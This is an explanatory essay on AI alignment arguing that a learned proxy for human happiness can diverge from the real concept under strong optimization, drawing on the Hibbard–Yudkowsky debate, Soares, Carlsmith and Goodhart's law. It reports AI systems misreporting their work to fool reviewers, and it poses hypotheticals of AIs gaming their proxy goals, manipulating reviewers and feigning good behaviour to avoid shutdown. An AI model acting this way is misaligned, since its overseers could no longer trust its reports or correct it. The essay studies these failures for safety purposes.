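# Strong optimization and the divergence of human and AI concepts

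## Learned concepts, hidden variables and optimization

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. This is difficult partly because a system needs some internal stand-in for human concepts. If someone wants a machine to make people happy, for example, the stand-in for happiness is usually a quantity the machine has learned from examples, which rises when people seem happy and falls when they seem miserable. In ordinary life the quantity and the concept may agree almost all the time. Since the early 2000s, some writers on AI safety have argued that this agreement can fail when a powerful system maximizes the quantity, because the highest values may lie in situations that nobody considered while teaching the concept. The system would then produce something that scores high on its measure of happiness but that people would not call happiness.

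### Happiness as a latent variable

A *world model* is the internal picture of the world that a person or an AI uses to predict and plan. For example, a driver may slow down beside a parked ice-cream van even with no child in sight, because the driver's world model includes the chance that a child is about to run out.

World models include many quantities that nobody observes directly. For example, a teacher infers how well a pupil understands fractions from the pupil's written answers. Statisticians call an inferred quantity of this kind a *latent variable*.

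Other people's happiness is also a latent variable. We infer a friend's happiness from signs such as a smile, how they describe their week, or whether they have stopped sleeping or taken up the piano again. We may have more direct access to our own happiness, though people misjudge that as well. When the signs diverge from the happiness, we care about the happiness. For example, parents who discover that a teacher dictated their child's cheerful letters from boarding school take no comfort in the letters' cheerful tone.

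### Familiar states, extreme states and optimization power

The *AI variable* is the quantity inside an AI, or inside a model that supplies its training signal, that stands in for the human concept. In the simplest case, it is the happiness score between 0 and 1 that a program assigns to a photograph of a face. In a larger system, it might be an internal quantity that no engineer designed but that rises whenever the system processes a description of a contented person.

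*Correspondence* means agreement between an AI variable and a human latent variable over a stated range of states. If the face program agrees with human judges on 99 out of 100 holiday snapshots, that is good evidence of correspondence over holiday snapshots. Testing more snapshots will not show whether the correspondence extends to theater masks or to the faces of patients under anesthetic.

*Familiar states* are situations like those in which the system learned its variable and people checked it. *Extreme states* are rare or absent among familiar states and occur mainly because something selects for them. Snow in July is rare but not extreme, because it can happen without anything selecting for it. A city with a smiling face printed on every wall, pavement and leaf would be extreme, because the only likely explanation is that something had been working to increase the number of smiling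 faces.

A milder version of this problem is familiar from ordinary management. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Lines of code were a *proxy*, a measure that someone pursues in place of what they really want, and paying for them weakened whatever connection they had with useful work. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it.

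How far a system gets from familiar states depends partly on its *optimization power*, which is how strongly it concentrates outcomes on high scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If there are N possible outcomes and n of them score at least as well as the one achieved, the optimization power is log₂(N/n) bits. Hitting a one-in-a-thousand outcome takes about 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome about 20. The figure depends on which outcomes count as possible and how likely each would be without optimization. It doesn't include the effort spent reaching the outcome. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems, but it is still useful for comparing processes.

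If someone uses the face program to pick the highest-scoring picture from an album of a thousand photographs, they exert about 10 bits of optimization, and the worst likely result is a grimace that the program scored too highly. A process that sets every pixel itself can exert far more. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, nearly all of them visual noise. If a single image has the top score, finding it takes 65,536 bits. The program's performance on the album doesn't guarantee that this image shows a happy person, or a person at all.

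### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

The best-known illustration of the worry began as a safety proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison considered how people might live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he could picture "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He wanted to give the machines emotions, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more capable ones as innate values, so that human happiness rewarded the capable machines and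 unhappiness punished them.

Hibbard worried that a machine maximizing average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children. He did not raise a similar doubt about the recognizer.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) remarked that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal that it could satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky (2008) used this example to criticize Hibbard in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he circulated in draft two years before publication. He asked whether a neural network that had learned to recognize smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class and, if so, whether a superintelligence that took its values from that network would fill the galaxy with smiley faces the size of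 molecules.

Within days of seeing the draft, Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, that he had never specified the kind of neural network Yudkowsky was criticizing. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions more accurately than humans do and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. He had also revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, with the humans' own agreement as the reward for getting it right. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a public rejoinder, Hibbard (2006) complained more sharply that Yudkowsky had assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

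Yudkowsky (2006), in a second reply to Hibbard, granted that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces. A trivial program could too, since two different image files contain different strings of 1s and 0s. Sorting new cases into "smile" and "not smile" is a different problem, because no image contains a label for its class. Suppose the training data contain three smiles marked as positive examples, with assorted dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as negative. Later the AI meets galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. One rule counts only human smiles as positive, and another counts the molecular faces as well. Both rules fit every training example, so which one the AI ends up with depends on how it generalizes.

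Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories* (August 2008) restated the point with numbers. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of the size described above, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Examples alone could single out one division only if they covered every image. Learning works in practice because the learner is biased toward some divisions over others, and its bias may differ from its teachers'.

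The post also retells a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky had never managed to trace to a source and which may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell the weather apart. Even if the story is false, it shows how a careful check can mislead. The researchers tested the network on photographs they had held back from training, but these came from the same batch, so the network could still classify them by the weather.

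Yudkowsky (2006), in his first reply to Hibbard, explained why the builders wouldn't notice the mistake and correct it. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so no one has occasion to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, its builders' frowns weigh little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

Hibbard (2006) made his best argument in his last message of the exchange. He observed that people agree about a great many classifications, well enough to know what others mean, and that nearly everyone would deny that a molecular smiley face is a human being. He concluded that an intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. But "agreeing with people" then becomes an AI variable too, and Yudkowsky had already suggested that tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might score highly on it. Human consensus does settle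 the case of the smiley face, now that somebody has thought of it. It is less clear how the machine would learn the consensus on cases that nobody has thought of, unless it extends its examples the way people would.

The smiley face example combines two problems. The first is that the AI draws the boundary of "smile" in the wrong place. The second remains even if the AI recognizes smiles correctly. Yudkowsky imagined that Hibbard had succeeded in giving the AI a concept that covered exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He wrote that such an AI would wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. This would still be horrific, because a smile is only a sign of what people wanted. According to Arbital, a world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than ours, but perhaps only 10^-30 as many as a dedicated smile-maker could produce.

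In a comment under the 2008 post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. He allowed that it might still fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal. This seems the right reading of the dispute, because a machine can have an accurate concept of human happiness and still pursue a different goal that it acquired in training. Hibbard's argument requires the concept and the goal to match, and he gave no mechanism that would keep them matched in situations far from the training examples.

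Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face argument, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he conceded that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He said this made the smiley-face argument "moot". Yet these modified humans are also an extreme state, which would be unlikely to arise unless something were selecting for satisfied humans. Earlier that year, he had proposed that designers define an AI's goals over its learned model of the world. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his writings, explains that such an agent sees little value in deluding itself, since according to its model nothing outside has improved.

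Even if an AI's goal refers to its world model rather than to observable signs, it remains unclear which part of the model the goal should refer to. This is the central question of *The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020). He argued that what people value depends on the latent variables in their world models, and on the actual states of those variables rather than anyone's estimates of them. For example, a person can hope that somebody who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. To serve that hope, an AI has to work out what the human variable corresponds to in its own model or in the world. Some variables may correspond to nothing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth was more hopeful about other cases. He suggested that even an alien mind with a very different world model could recognize the pattern that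 people call a tree, because examining one tree tells you something about the others.

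## The argument in five steps

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth left open the general question of when a variable in one world model corresponds to something in another. For the argument about extreme states, it is enough to compare the two variables one state at a time.

### Correspondence over a set of states

For a state of the world s, let H(s) be the value of the human latent variable, for example how happy the people in that state actually are, and let A(s) be the value of the AI variable, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two variables correspond over a set of states S, within a tolerance ε, if A(s) and H(s) differ by at most ε in every state in S. This definition assumes that the human concept has a value in every state in S, which is doubtful for very strange states.

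Tests usually establish something weaker, because they measure the average difference between the two variables over a sample of familiar states. That average can be low even if the errors in a few rare states are enormous. Suppose that A and H are equal in all but one state in a million, that in those rare states A is 1 and H is 0, and that A never rises above 0.95 anywhere else. The mean error is then one in a million. Someone who tests 10,000 states at random has only about a 1% chance of finding one of the rare states. But a process that picks the state with the highest A will pick one every time, and by Yudkowsky's measure this takes only about 20 bits of optimization.

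To serve people well, an AI that maximizes A would not need to agree with them about every conceivable state, only about the states it could actually bring about. Even among those, some errors matter much more than others. If A is far too low in a wonderful state, people miss out on that state, whereas the AI has a reason to produce a terrible state if A is far too high there.

### The steps and the evidence for them

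The argument runs as follows:

1. The AI variable tracks the human latent variable in familiar states.
2. That agreement does not settle how the two compare in other states.
3. Strong optimization of the AI variable moves the world into extreme states.
4. In some extreme states the AI variable is high and the human latent variable is low, and the optimizer favors those states.
5. The result is therefore bad by human standards.

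Developers can check step 1 directly by comparing an AI's judgments with people's in new but ordinary cases. They can also look inside the model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that researchers who do this often find internal representations that people can recognize, though he warns of serious selection effects in this evidence. A gap in everyday work between the score and what it is meant to measure would be evidence against the step. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reported such gaps. AI systems sometimes wrote up their work in ways that convinced reviewers they had accomplished something when they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' assessment of quality could be a surprisingly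 poor guide to actual progress. These failures don't depend on extreme states, because the score was unreliable to begin with.

Step 2 is close to a point of logic. Many different variables fit any finite set of examples, as Yudkowsky's two rules for smiles did. Carlsmith objects to relying heavily on this, because it applies to all of machine learning, and machine learning systems often do well in new conditions. Image classifiers misclassify some doctored pictures that no human would, but they can still be reliable enough to use on photographs unlike those they were trained on. He adds that anyone who treats an AI's strange behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should treat its good behavior as evidence that alignment is easier. The logical point shows that divergence is possible, but showing that it is likely requires evidence about how real learners extend their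 concepts, including whether the structure of the world leads different minds to the same concepts.

Step 3 claims both that something optimizes the variable strongly and that the highest attainable values lie outside familiar states. If ordinary good lives already scored near the top, an optimizer would gain little by trying anything stranger. The example of the AI that wires faces into permanent smiles suggests why such lives might not score that high, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a similar risk for an AI whose reward depends on people's signals of happiness and distress. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in a passage that Carlsmith quotes that a superintelligent AI would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because greater intelligence brings more options.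 Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Some unfamiliar states would also arise without anything selecting for them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects a world transformed by AI to differ greatly from ours in many ways, so people would have to extend their concepts to it.

The optimizer in step 4 favors states with a high A, whether A is high because the people are happy or because it overestimates their happiness. When an overestimate is easier to reach than real happiness with the same score, the optimizer chooses the overestimate. To show why this matters, Carlsmith compares classifying unfamiliar pictures of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. His intuition is that the second task needs a concept closer to the human one, because the concept itself comes under optimization pressure.

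One can test step 4 by searching for the highest-scoring states and having people judge them. For cats, Carlsmith considers either asking an AI model for the most cat-like image possible, which currently produces quite reasonable pictures, or adjusting an image little by little to raise the probability that a classifier assigns to "cat". He leans toward the second method because a model may not know which image it would find most cat-like, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. But he finds the choice somewhat unclear, and he doesn't know what a similar search would find if someone could run it on a human being. If the images found this way reliably looked like cats to people, that would be evidence against step 4, at least for the concept of a cat.

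Step 5 can fail even if the other four hold, because the two variables can diverge without disaster. Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in certain other cases. If the AI uses schmonesty to rule out actions, it may still refuse to lie in the unusual case that matters, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched hypotheticals and both be trustworthy. Even the most schmonest action available might have nothing to do with seizing power.

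He is much less hopeful about an AI that optimizes the long-term future for slightly wrong values, and he accepts that if it optimized hard enough, the resulting world would be roughly worthless by human standards. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a few humanlike drives would not prevent this. Flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems, so a superintelligence would have to care about flourishing people specifically. Otherwise it might keep a version of humanity edited to its own taste. The fifth step is therefore much stronger for an AI variable that ranks whole futures than for one that only screens out forbidden actions.

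### Soares's two failures

The five steps describe an AI that pursues a near-copy of happiness. An AI can also seem to pursue happiness in training without pursuing anything like it. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) compares the two cases. In both, the AI spends its training telling people jokes, buying them flowers and listening to their troubles.

The first AI cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in cases that it could not reach while it was weak. Once it is more capable, it locks each person in a separate, heavily guarded cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second AI has a mixture of goals other than happiness, such as basic desires for energy and memory, which in training happened to balance out at behavior that made people happy. Greater capability and new circumstances upset that balance, and the AI uses most of the universe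 for things that involve little happiness.

Soares thought the two failures needed different remedies. For the first, developers have to make the AI's concept match theirs even in the extreme cases that a powerful AI can reach. For the second, they have to get the AI to care about one particular concept. He thought "misgeneralization" was a misleading word for both failures, especially for the second. Primates who invent condoms, for example, were never pursuing reproductive fitness, so they have not extended that concept in a strange direction. He also said that one AI could fail in both ways, or in other ways. An AI might want something else entirely and behave well only because it knew that people would otherwise shut it down.

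Only the first AI fits the five steps as stated. The second fails step 1 because nothing inside it tracks happiness. The two AIs' behavior looks the same in training, so developers could not tell from that behavior which one they had.

Several commenters under the post denied that the two failures differ in kind. One argued that the first is a special case of the second, because if opiates best satisfy the AI's concept of happiness, then some other goal produced its good behavior all along, and it hardly matters whether there was one such goal or a thousand. This commenter also doubted that "one clean goal" has an objective meaning, since what counts as one goal depends on the concepts used to describe it. Another commenter said that the two AIs pursued different varieties of "shmappiness", which correlated with happiness only in training.

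These commenters have a point, because one can always write a fixed trade-off between energy, memory and other goals as a single quantity and use that as the AI variable in the argument. But the difference still matters to anyone trying to repair the AI. Showing the first AI more unusual cases, such as the cells, might correct its concept of happiness. The second AI has no such concept among its motives, so the same cases might teach it only to avoid cells.

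Other commenters kept the distinction but disputed the labels. One classed the first failure as misspecification, meaning that the designers had set the wrong objective. On this view, an AI rewarded for making people happy is still doing well on its training objective when it puts them in heroin cells. Whether that is right depends on what the trainers rewarded, which Soares's story doesn't specify. If a program scored smiling faces, the drugged prisoners might score well, and the objective was wrong. If human judges scored each case and would have been horrified by the cells, the AI extended a reasonable objective in the wrong direction.

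A commenter who defended the word "misgeneralization" applied it to the goal an observer would infer from a system's behavior. The commenter's example was an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun. In training, the agent went for a coin, and "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behavior. When experimenters moved the coin to the other side of the level, the agent still ran right. This is direct evidence for step 2 in a real system, but it tells us little about extreme states, because moving a coin is a mild change that nothing had selected for.

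### Knowing the concept and pursuing it

Soares separated the two failures partly because he had often met people who thought a smarter AI would avoid the first, since it would know what people mean by "make people happy". He agreed that it would know this. GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading model, could already explain why filling isolated people with opioids shouldn't count. But if trainers rewarded an AI for making people happy and separately taught a system to work out what people mean by happiness, the two resulting concepts might differ wildly in unusual cases, even though the trainers had used the word "happy" for both.

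Such an AI would have two variables, K(s), which it uses to answer questions about happiness, and A(s), which it uses to choose what to do. Asking the AI questions tests K, but the five steps are about A. An AI whose K agreed with H in every state that anyone could describe might still put people in cells and, if asked, correctly explain that they weren't happy there. Similarly, a person can understand why natural selection made sex pleasurable and still use contraception.

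Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should nevertheless make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished an AI that understands human values from one that gives people a usable function for telling good outcomes from bad, and both of these from an AI that cares about the good outcomes. An AI that merely understands might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answered openly, and Barnett put its accuracy close to an average person's, so he considered it well on the way to providing the usable function. He argued that MIRI's researchers had described providing that function as a hard problem in its own right. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

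This weakens the older worry that nobody could write down a goal much better than counting smiles, because engineers could now build a goal out of a language model's judgments. But if a powerful system maximized those judgments, they would become the AI variable, and the five steps would apply to them. A language model's match with an average person on the questions people normally ask is evidence for step 1. Whether the match would last while a powerful system searched for the highest-rated outcome is a separate question, which depends on how learned models of human judgment behave when something optimizes against them.

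Carlsmith gives a reason to expect K and A to be related. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, so it needs concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before the training that shapes its conduct. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to structure its motives. Natural selection couldn't use a concept of inclusive genetic fitness in this way, because humans had no such concept until recently. Carlsmith grants that training may not use a concept just because it is available. Researchers would have better evidence if they found the internal quantity behind the model's explanations of happiness, altered it, and saw the model's choices change to match. That would give them some reason to think that K and A were the same variable, at least in the states they had tried.

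## How this differs from ordinary Goodhart failure

Even if the quantity behind an AI's explanations of happiness also steered its choices, it would still be an imperfect estimate, and an AI that always takes the highest-scoring option will tend to take one it has overrated. Statisticians have studied this tendency for decades, mostly in settings where it does modest harm. The argument about extreme states depends on a rarer and much worse kind of error.

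### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a manager who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors in each average out to zero, the manager should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to come out on top if the manager has overestimated it.

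In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who chooses that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is not too low on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, or the manager wouldn't have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, because its estimate played no part in making it the best, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

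The shortfall shrinks when the options differ in true value. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and falls short by 0.54 on average. (The paper originally gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) The shortfall also shrinks when the estimates share their errors, since a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't favor any option.

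Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgment about how good such options usually are. This lowers high estimates, especially noisy ones. If the estimates are all equally noisy and share a prior, their order doesn't change. The manager in the simplest example therefore chose as well as the evidence allowed, and only expected too much. One reader of Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) concluded that people should usually keep their choice and budget for a lower return.

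Unequal noise is more dangerous than equal noise. Arbital gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, which an agent estimates with a standard error of $2, and five that lose $20 each, which it estimates with a standard error of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten. A good prior would prevent this if the agent knew which estimates were noisy. But according to Arbital, the prior and the noise levels are also estimates, and a search over enough options will find ones where they are wrong.

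### When the error is in the goal

Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's Curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Let V be what people value and U the function that an AI optimizes instead. V corresponds to H in the five steps, and U corresponds to A. Even if U is right on average, a search for the highest U will tend to find states where U exceeds V, as in step 4. The more states the AI can search, the smaller and more obscure the errors it will find.

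Smith and Winkler's manager wants money and eventually finds out that the project earned less than the analysis predicted. This AI, by contrast, wants U and gets as much U as it expected, so although people are disappointed, nothing in its own experience prompts it to revise its estimates.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal. Garrabrant introduced them in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with a basketball example for each, usually using height as the proxy for skill.

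*Regressional Goodhart* is the same as the optimizer's curse. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error, so a random seven-footer will probably be a worse basketball player than the best player, who is shorter. In *causal Goodhart*, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Garrabrant's example reverses the roles, making skill the proxy and height the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall, and starts practicing basketball. In *adversarial Goodhart*, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as when a hopeful player lies about his height. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.

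Manheim and Garrabrant further divided extremal failures into two kinds. In the first, people have fitted too simple a rule to too few observations, such as a straight line to a relationship that curves slightly. The line is nearly right where the observations lie and gets worse further out. In the second, the rule is correct where people observed it, but a different rule applies elsewhere. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to the speed it was designed for and too low in a hurricane.

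The five-step argument describes extremal Goodhart, though its best-known illustration also involves a causal failure. Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is whether it disappears when one only selects among worlds and doesn't intervene in them. Someone who picked the smiliest of a thousand real towns would probably find a happy one, but someone who wired people's faces to smile would get the smiles without the happiness. The boundary between the two kinds is not always clear. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an AI that manipulates the people whose values it is supposed to learn, and suggests that this might be extremal, causal or a fifth type.

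Demski and Garrabrant also suggested that as optimization gets stronger, the four types tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They found extremal failure especially worrying because there may be no sign of it under weak optimization.

### One state in a million

A variant of the earlier one-in-a-million example shows how this can happen. Suppose again that the AI's score equals the human value in all but one state in a million, but that both now follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) in those matching states. In the remaining states, the AI's score is 10 and the human value is −10. Across all states, the correlation between score and value is about 0.9998.

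Now suppose the AI draws some number of states at random and chooses the one with the highest score. If the sample contains an odd state, the AI will almost always choose one, because an ordinary state has almost no chance of scoring 10.

| States compared | Chance that an odd state is among them | Typical value of the best ordinary state | Average human value of the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
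| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9 | −4.5 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 5.3 | −10.0 |

When the AI picks the best of 100 states, its choice is almost surely fine. Developers who tried searches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 states would see the results improve each time, and would most likely never encounter an odd state. The average result keeps improving until the AI compares about 20,000 states, but by the time it compares a million, the average result is far worse than a state chosen at random.

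Ordinary noise with the same correlation does almost no damage. If the score were the human value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation would again be about 0.9998. The highest-scoring of a million states would then be worth about 4.86, only 0.002 less than its score. Developers therefore can't tell which of these two situations they are in from a correlation measured across all states. The damage also depends on how many states the AI compares and how it chooses among them. An AI that picked at random from the top 1% would choose an odd state only about once in 10,000 tries.

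The example assumes that odd states exist and that the AI can reach them, so it is not evidence that real AI variables have such states. It also understates the problem in one way, because the AI draws its states at random. A system that constructs states deliberately could go straight to an odd one if it knew what gave those states their high scores.

Arbital points out that maximizing happiness would also increase the number of smiles, but maximizing smiles would leave no happiness. The example has a similar asymmetry. The state that people value most has a high score, but the states with the highest score are the ones people value least. Correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't reveal this asymmetry. Arbital tentatively suggests that the smile count has many separate peaks, and that the one at true happiness isn't the highest.

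An AI's learned concept of happiness can give happy people high scores and still give its very highest scores to terrible states. The natural test, showing the AI happy people and checking that they score well, would miss this. Finding the terrible states requires searching for the highest-scoring states.

### When a proxy survives optimization

According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, but Garrabrant identified a case where it does little harm. Suppose a goal and a proxy are jointly normal and positively correlated, and someone who can see only the proxy picks the option with the highest proxy value. The goal will be less extreme than the proxy but probably still very high, and no other way of choosing would do better.

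Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculated how high. They wrote the proxy as the goal plus an error. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between the two, with a larger than b. Among the options whose proxy value exceeds a high threshold m, the goal then averages about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the goal has variance 4 and the error has variance 1, with no covariance, this comes to 0.8m, so the goal keeps rising with the threshold.

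Within the selected group, however, the correlation between the goal and the proxy falls toward zero. The selected options are all very good, but their scores are nearly identical, so the small differences between them are a poor guide to which is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. A fading correlation among the top-scoring options is therefore not a reliable sign of disaster.

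This reassurance depends on large errors being rare, as they are in a normal distribution, and it can fail when the errors have heavier tails than the goal. It also depends on the relationship between the proxy and the goal continuing unchanged into the extremes. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which the same correlated pair is limited to points within a fixed distance of the center. In a small sample, the point with the highest proxy value will tend to have a good value for the goal too. But with enough samples, that point will be at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is as high as possible and the goal is only average. Smiles may be subject to a similar limit, because matter used to make smiles can't be used to keep people alive.

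In *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied when independent errors do serious harm. A reader objected that independence was implausible, because the usual worry is that a proxy behaves differently in different domains. A smile on a human-looking face is a sign of a happy human in the ordinary world, but not in a world with far more lifeless copies of humans than actual humans. Replying to a different comment, one of the two said they had assumed independence to study the regressional case, and that extremal Goodhart was probably more important overall. Independent noise doesn't capture the danger in the five steps, where the AI's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of states.

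### A stand-in and the thing itself

Everything so far applies to any score, whether it is a count of lines of code or a neural network's learned concept of happiness. But people who count lines of code know that the count is a stand-in, whereas a learned concept is supposed to be the concept itself. This affects what people can do about errors in the learned concept.

People can usually say in advance how an ordinary proxy will differ from the goal it stands for. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) observes that if a team's developers each write 40% more lines after adopting AI tools, the team has measured verbosity, and that replacing 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones looks like a loss by this measure. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* mentions reports of developers who run AI agents on nonsense projects to climb leaderboards that rank them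 by how much text their agents process. Anyone who understands these measures could have predicted both problems.

A learned concept doesn't come with a list of the states where it stops working, whereas a wind gauge can come with a stated maximum speed. If the concept's developers could name such a state, they would add it to the training examples, so the errors that remain tend to be ones nobody has thought of. Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, called regressional and extremal failures mistakes of over-optimization that should be avoidable, since people already know what to worry about. That seems to fit the gauge better than the learned concept.

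People can also unconsciously start to treat a proxy as the goal. *The Developer Productivity Trap* describes 2012 research by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, who called this surrogation. A manager who does this may no longer see the gap between lines of code and useful work. A colleague can still point it out, because both of them understand what useful work is apart from the count. Pointing out such a gap is harder for an AI variable that nobody designed.

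More data reduces errors from random noise, since taking four independent measurements instead of one halves the standard error. It also helps when a rule was fitted to too few observations, because the true relationship eventually becomes visible. But it does not fix a bad definition. If a manager measures programmers' productivity by lines of code, counting the lines more carefully does not make them a better measure.

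Whether more data would correct a learned concept depends on where the data come from. In the one-in-a-million example, even a million random states might not include an odd one, and if they did, a learner might treat it as a labeling mistake. If the odd states are extreme, they may never occur among familiar states, so no amount of ordinary data would reveal them. If people have defined the target badly, better data would only bring the AI closer to that bad target.

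Wentworth suggested in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that more data could even do harm. He argued that any process for collecting data on what people want is "at best a proxy for actual human values". But, like Carlsmith, he thought that training might draw on a concept the AI already had. Human feedback could lead the AI to use its own concept of human values, since that concept would explain the feedback well. The feedback would have to be good enough to point to the concept but too noisy for the AI to learn the quirks of the feedback process instead. Wentworth was not sure that any data would meet both conditions. Even assuming the AI had the concept, he gave this path only a 10–20% chance of success.

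Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A programmer who opens a padded file can see the padding. Failures in schools are slightly harder to notice. *What Is Campbell's Law* (2012), on the education writer Diane Ravitch's blog, quotes the social scientist Donald Campbell's 1976 warning that achievement tests lose their value as indicators once scores become the goal of teaching. A parent looking only at the scores would not know this had happened, but could find out by giving the child an unfamiliar problem.

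Some failures of a learned concept would be at least as obvious as ordinary Goodhart failures. Anyone shown Soares's guarded cells would recognize that the prisoners were not happy, so a person who reviewed the AI's plan beforehand could reject it. But a learned concept may work well for years before it fails, and that record gives people a reason to stop reviewing the AI's plans. Few people would trust lines of code that far, because they are such a poor measure.

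Human review of an AI's plans is less reliable when the score the AI optimizes comes from people's own judgments. Demski and Garrabrant argue that human judgment could not be trusted on proposals heavily optimized to look good to it. They add that the problem would remain even if an AI's judgments about values matched a human's perfectly. In that case, the person reviewing the plan would make the same mistake as the AI.

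## Optimizing what can be observed instead of the thing valued

If an AI's goal is a person's approval, it can succeed with a bad plan that looks good enough for the person to approve by mistake. So it matters exactly which quantity an AI maximizes. Three are easy to confuse: the observations the AI expects, a person's estimate of a plan's value, and the plan's actual value.

### Three targets

Suppose an AI runs a care home for people whose families live abroad. Each week the home's cameras produce photographs, which the AI scores and then sends to the families. The AI picks an action a, such as hiring more nurses, which leads to some state of the world s. The AI and the families see only the photographs, o, and not the whole of s. As before, H(s) is how happy the residents actually are.

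If the AI's goal concerns its *observations*, it has a score R(o), for example the share of faces that are smiling. It then chooses the action that maximizes the score it expects:

E[R(o) | a].

If its goal is the families' *estimate*, it maximizes

E[Ĥ(o) | a],

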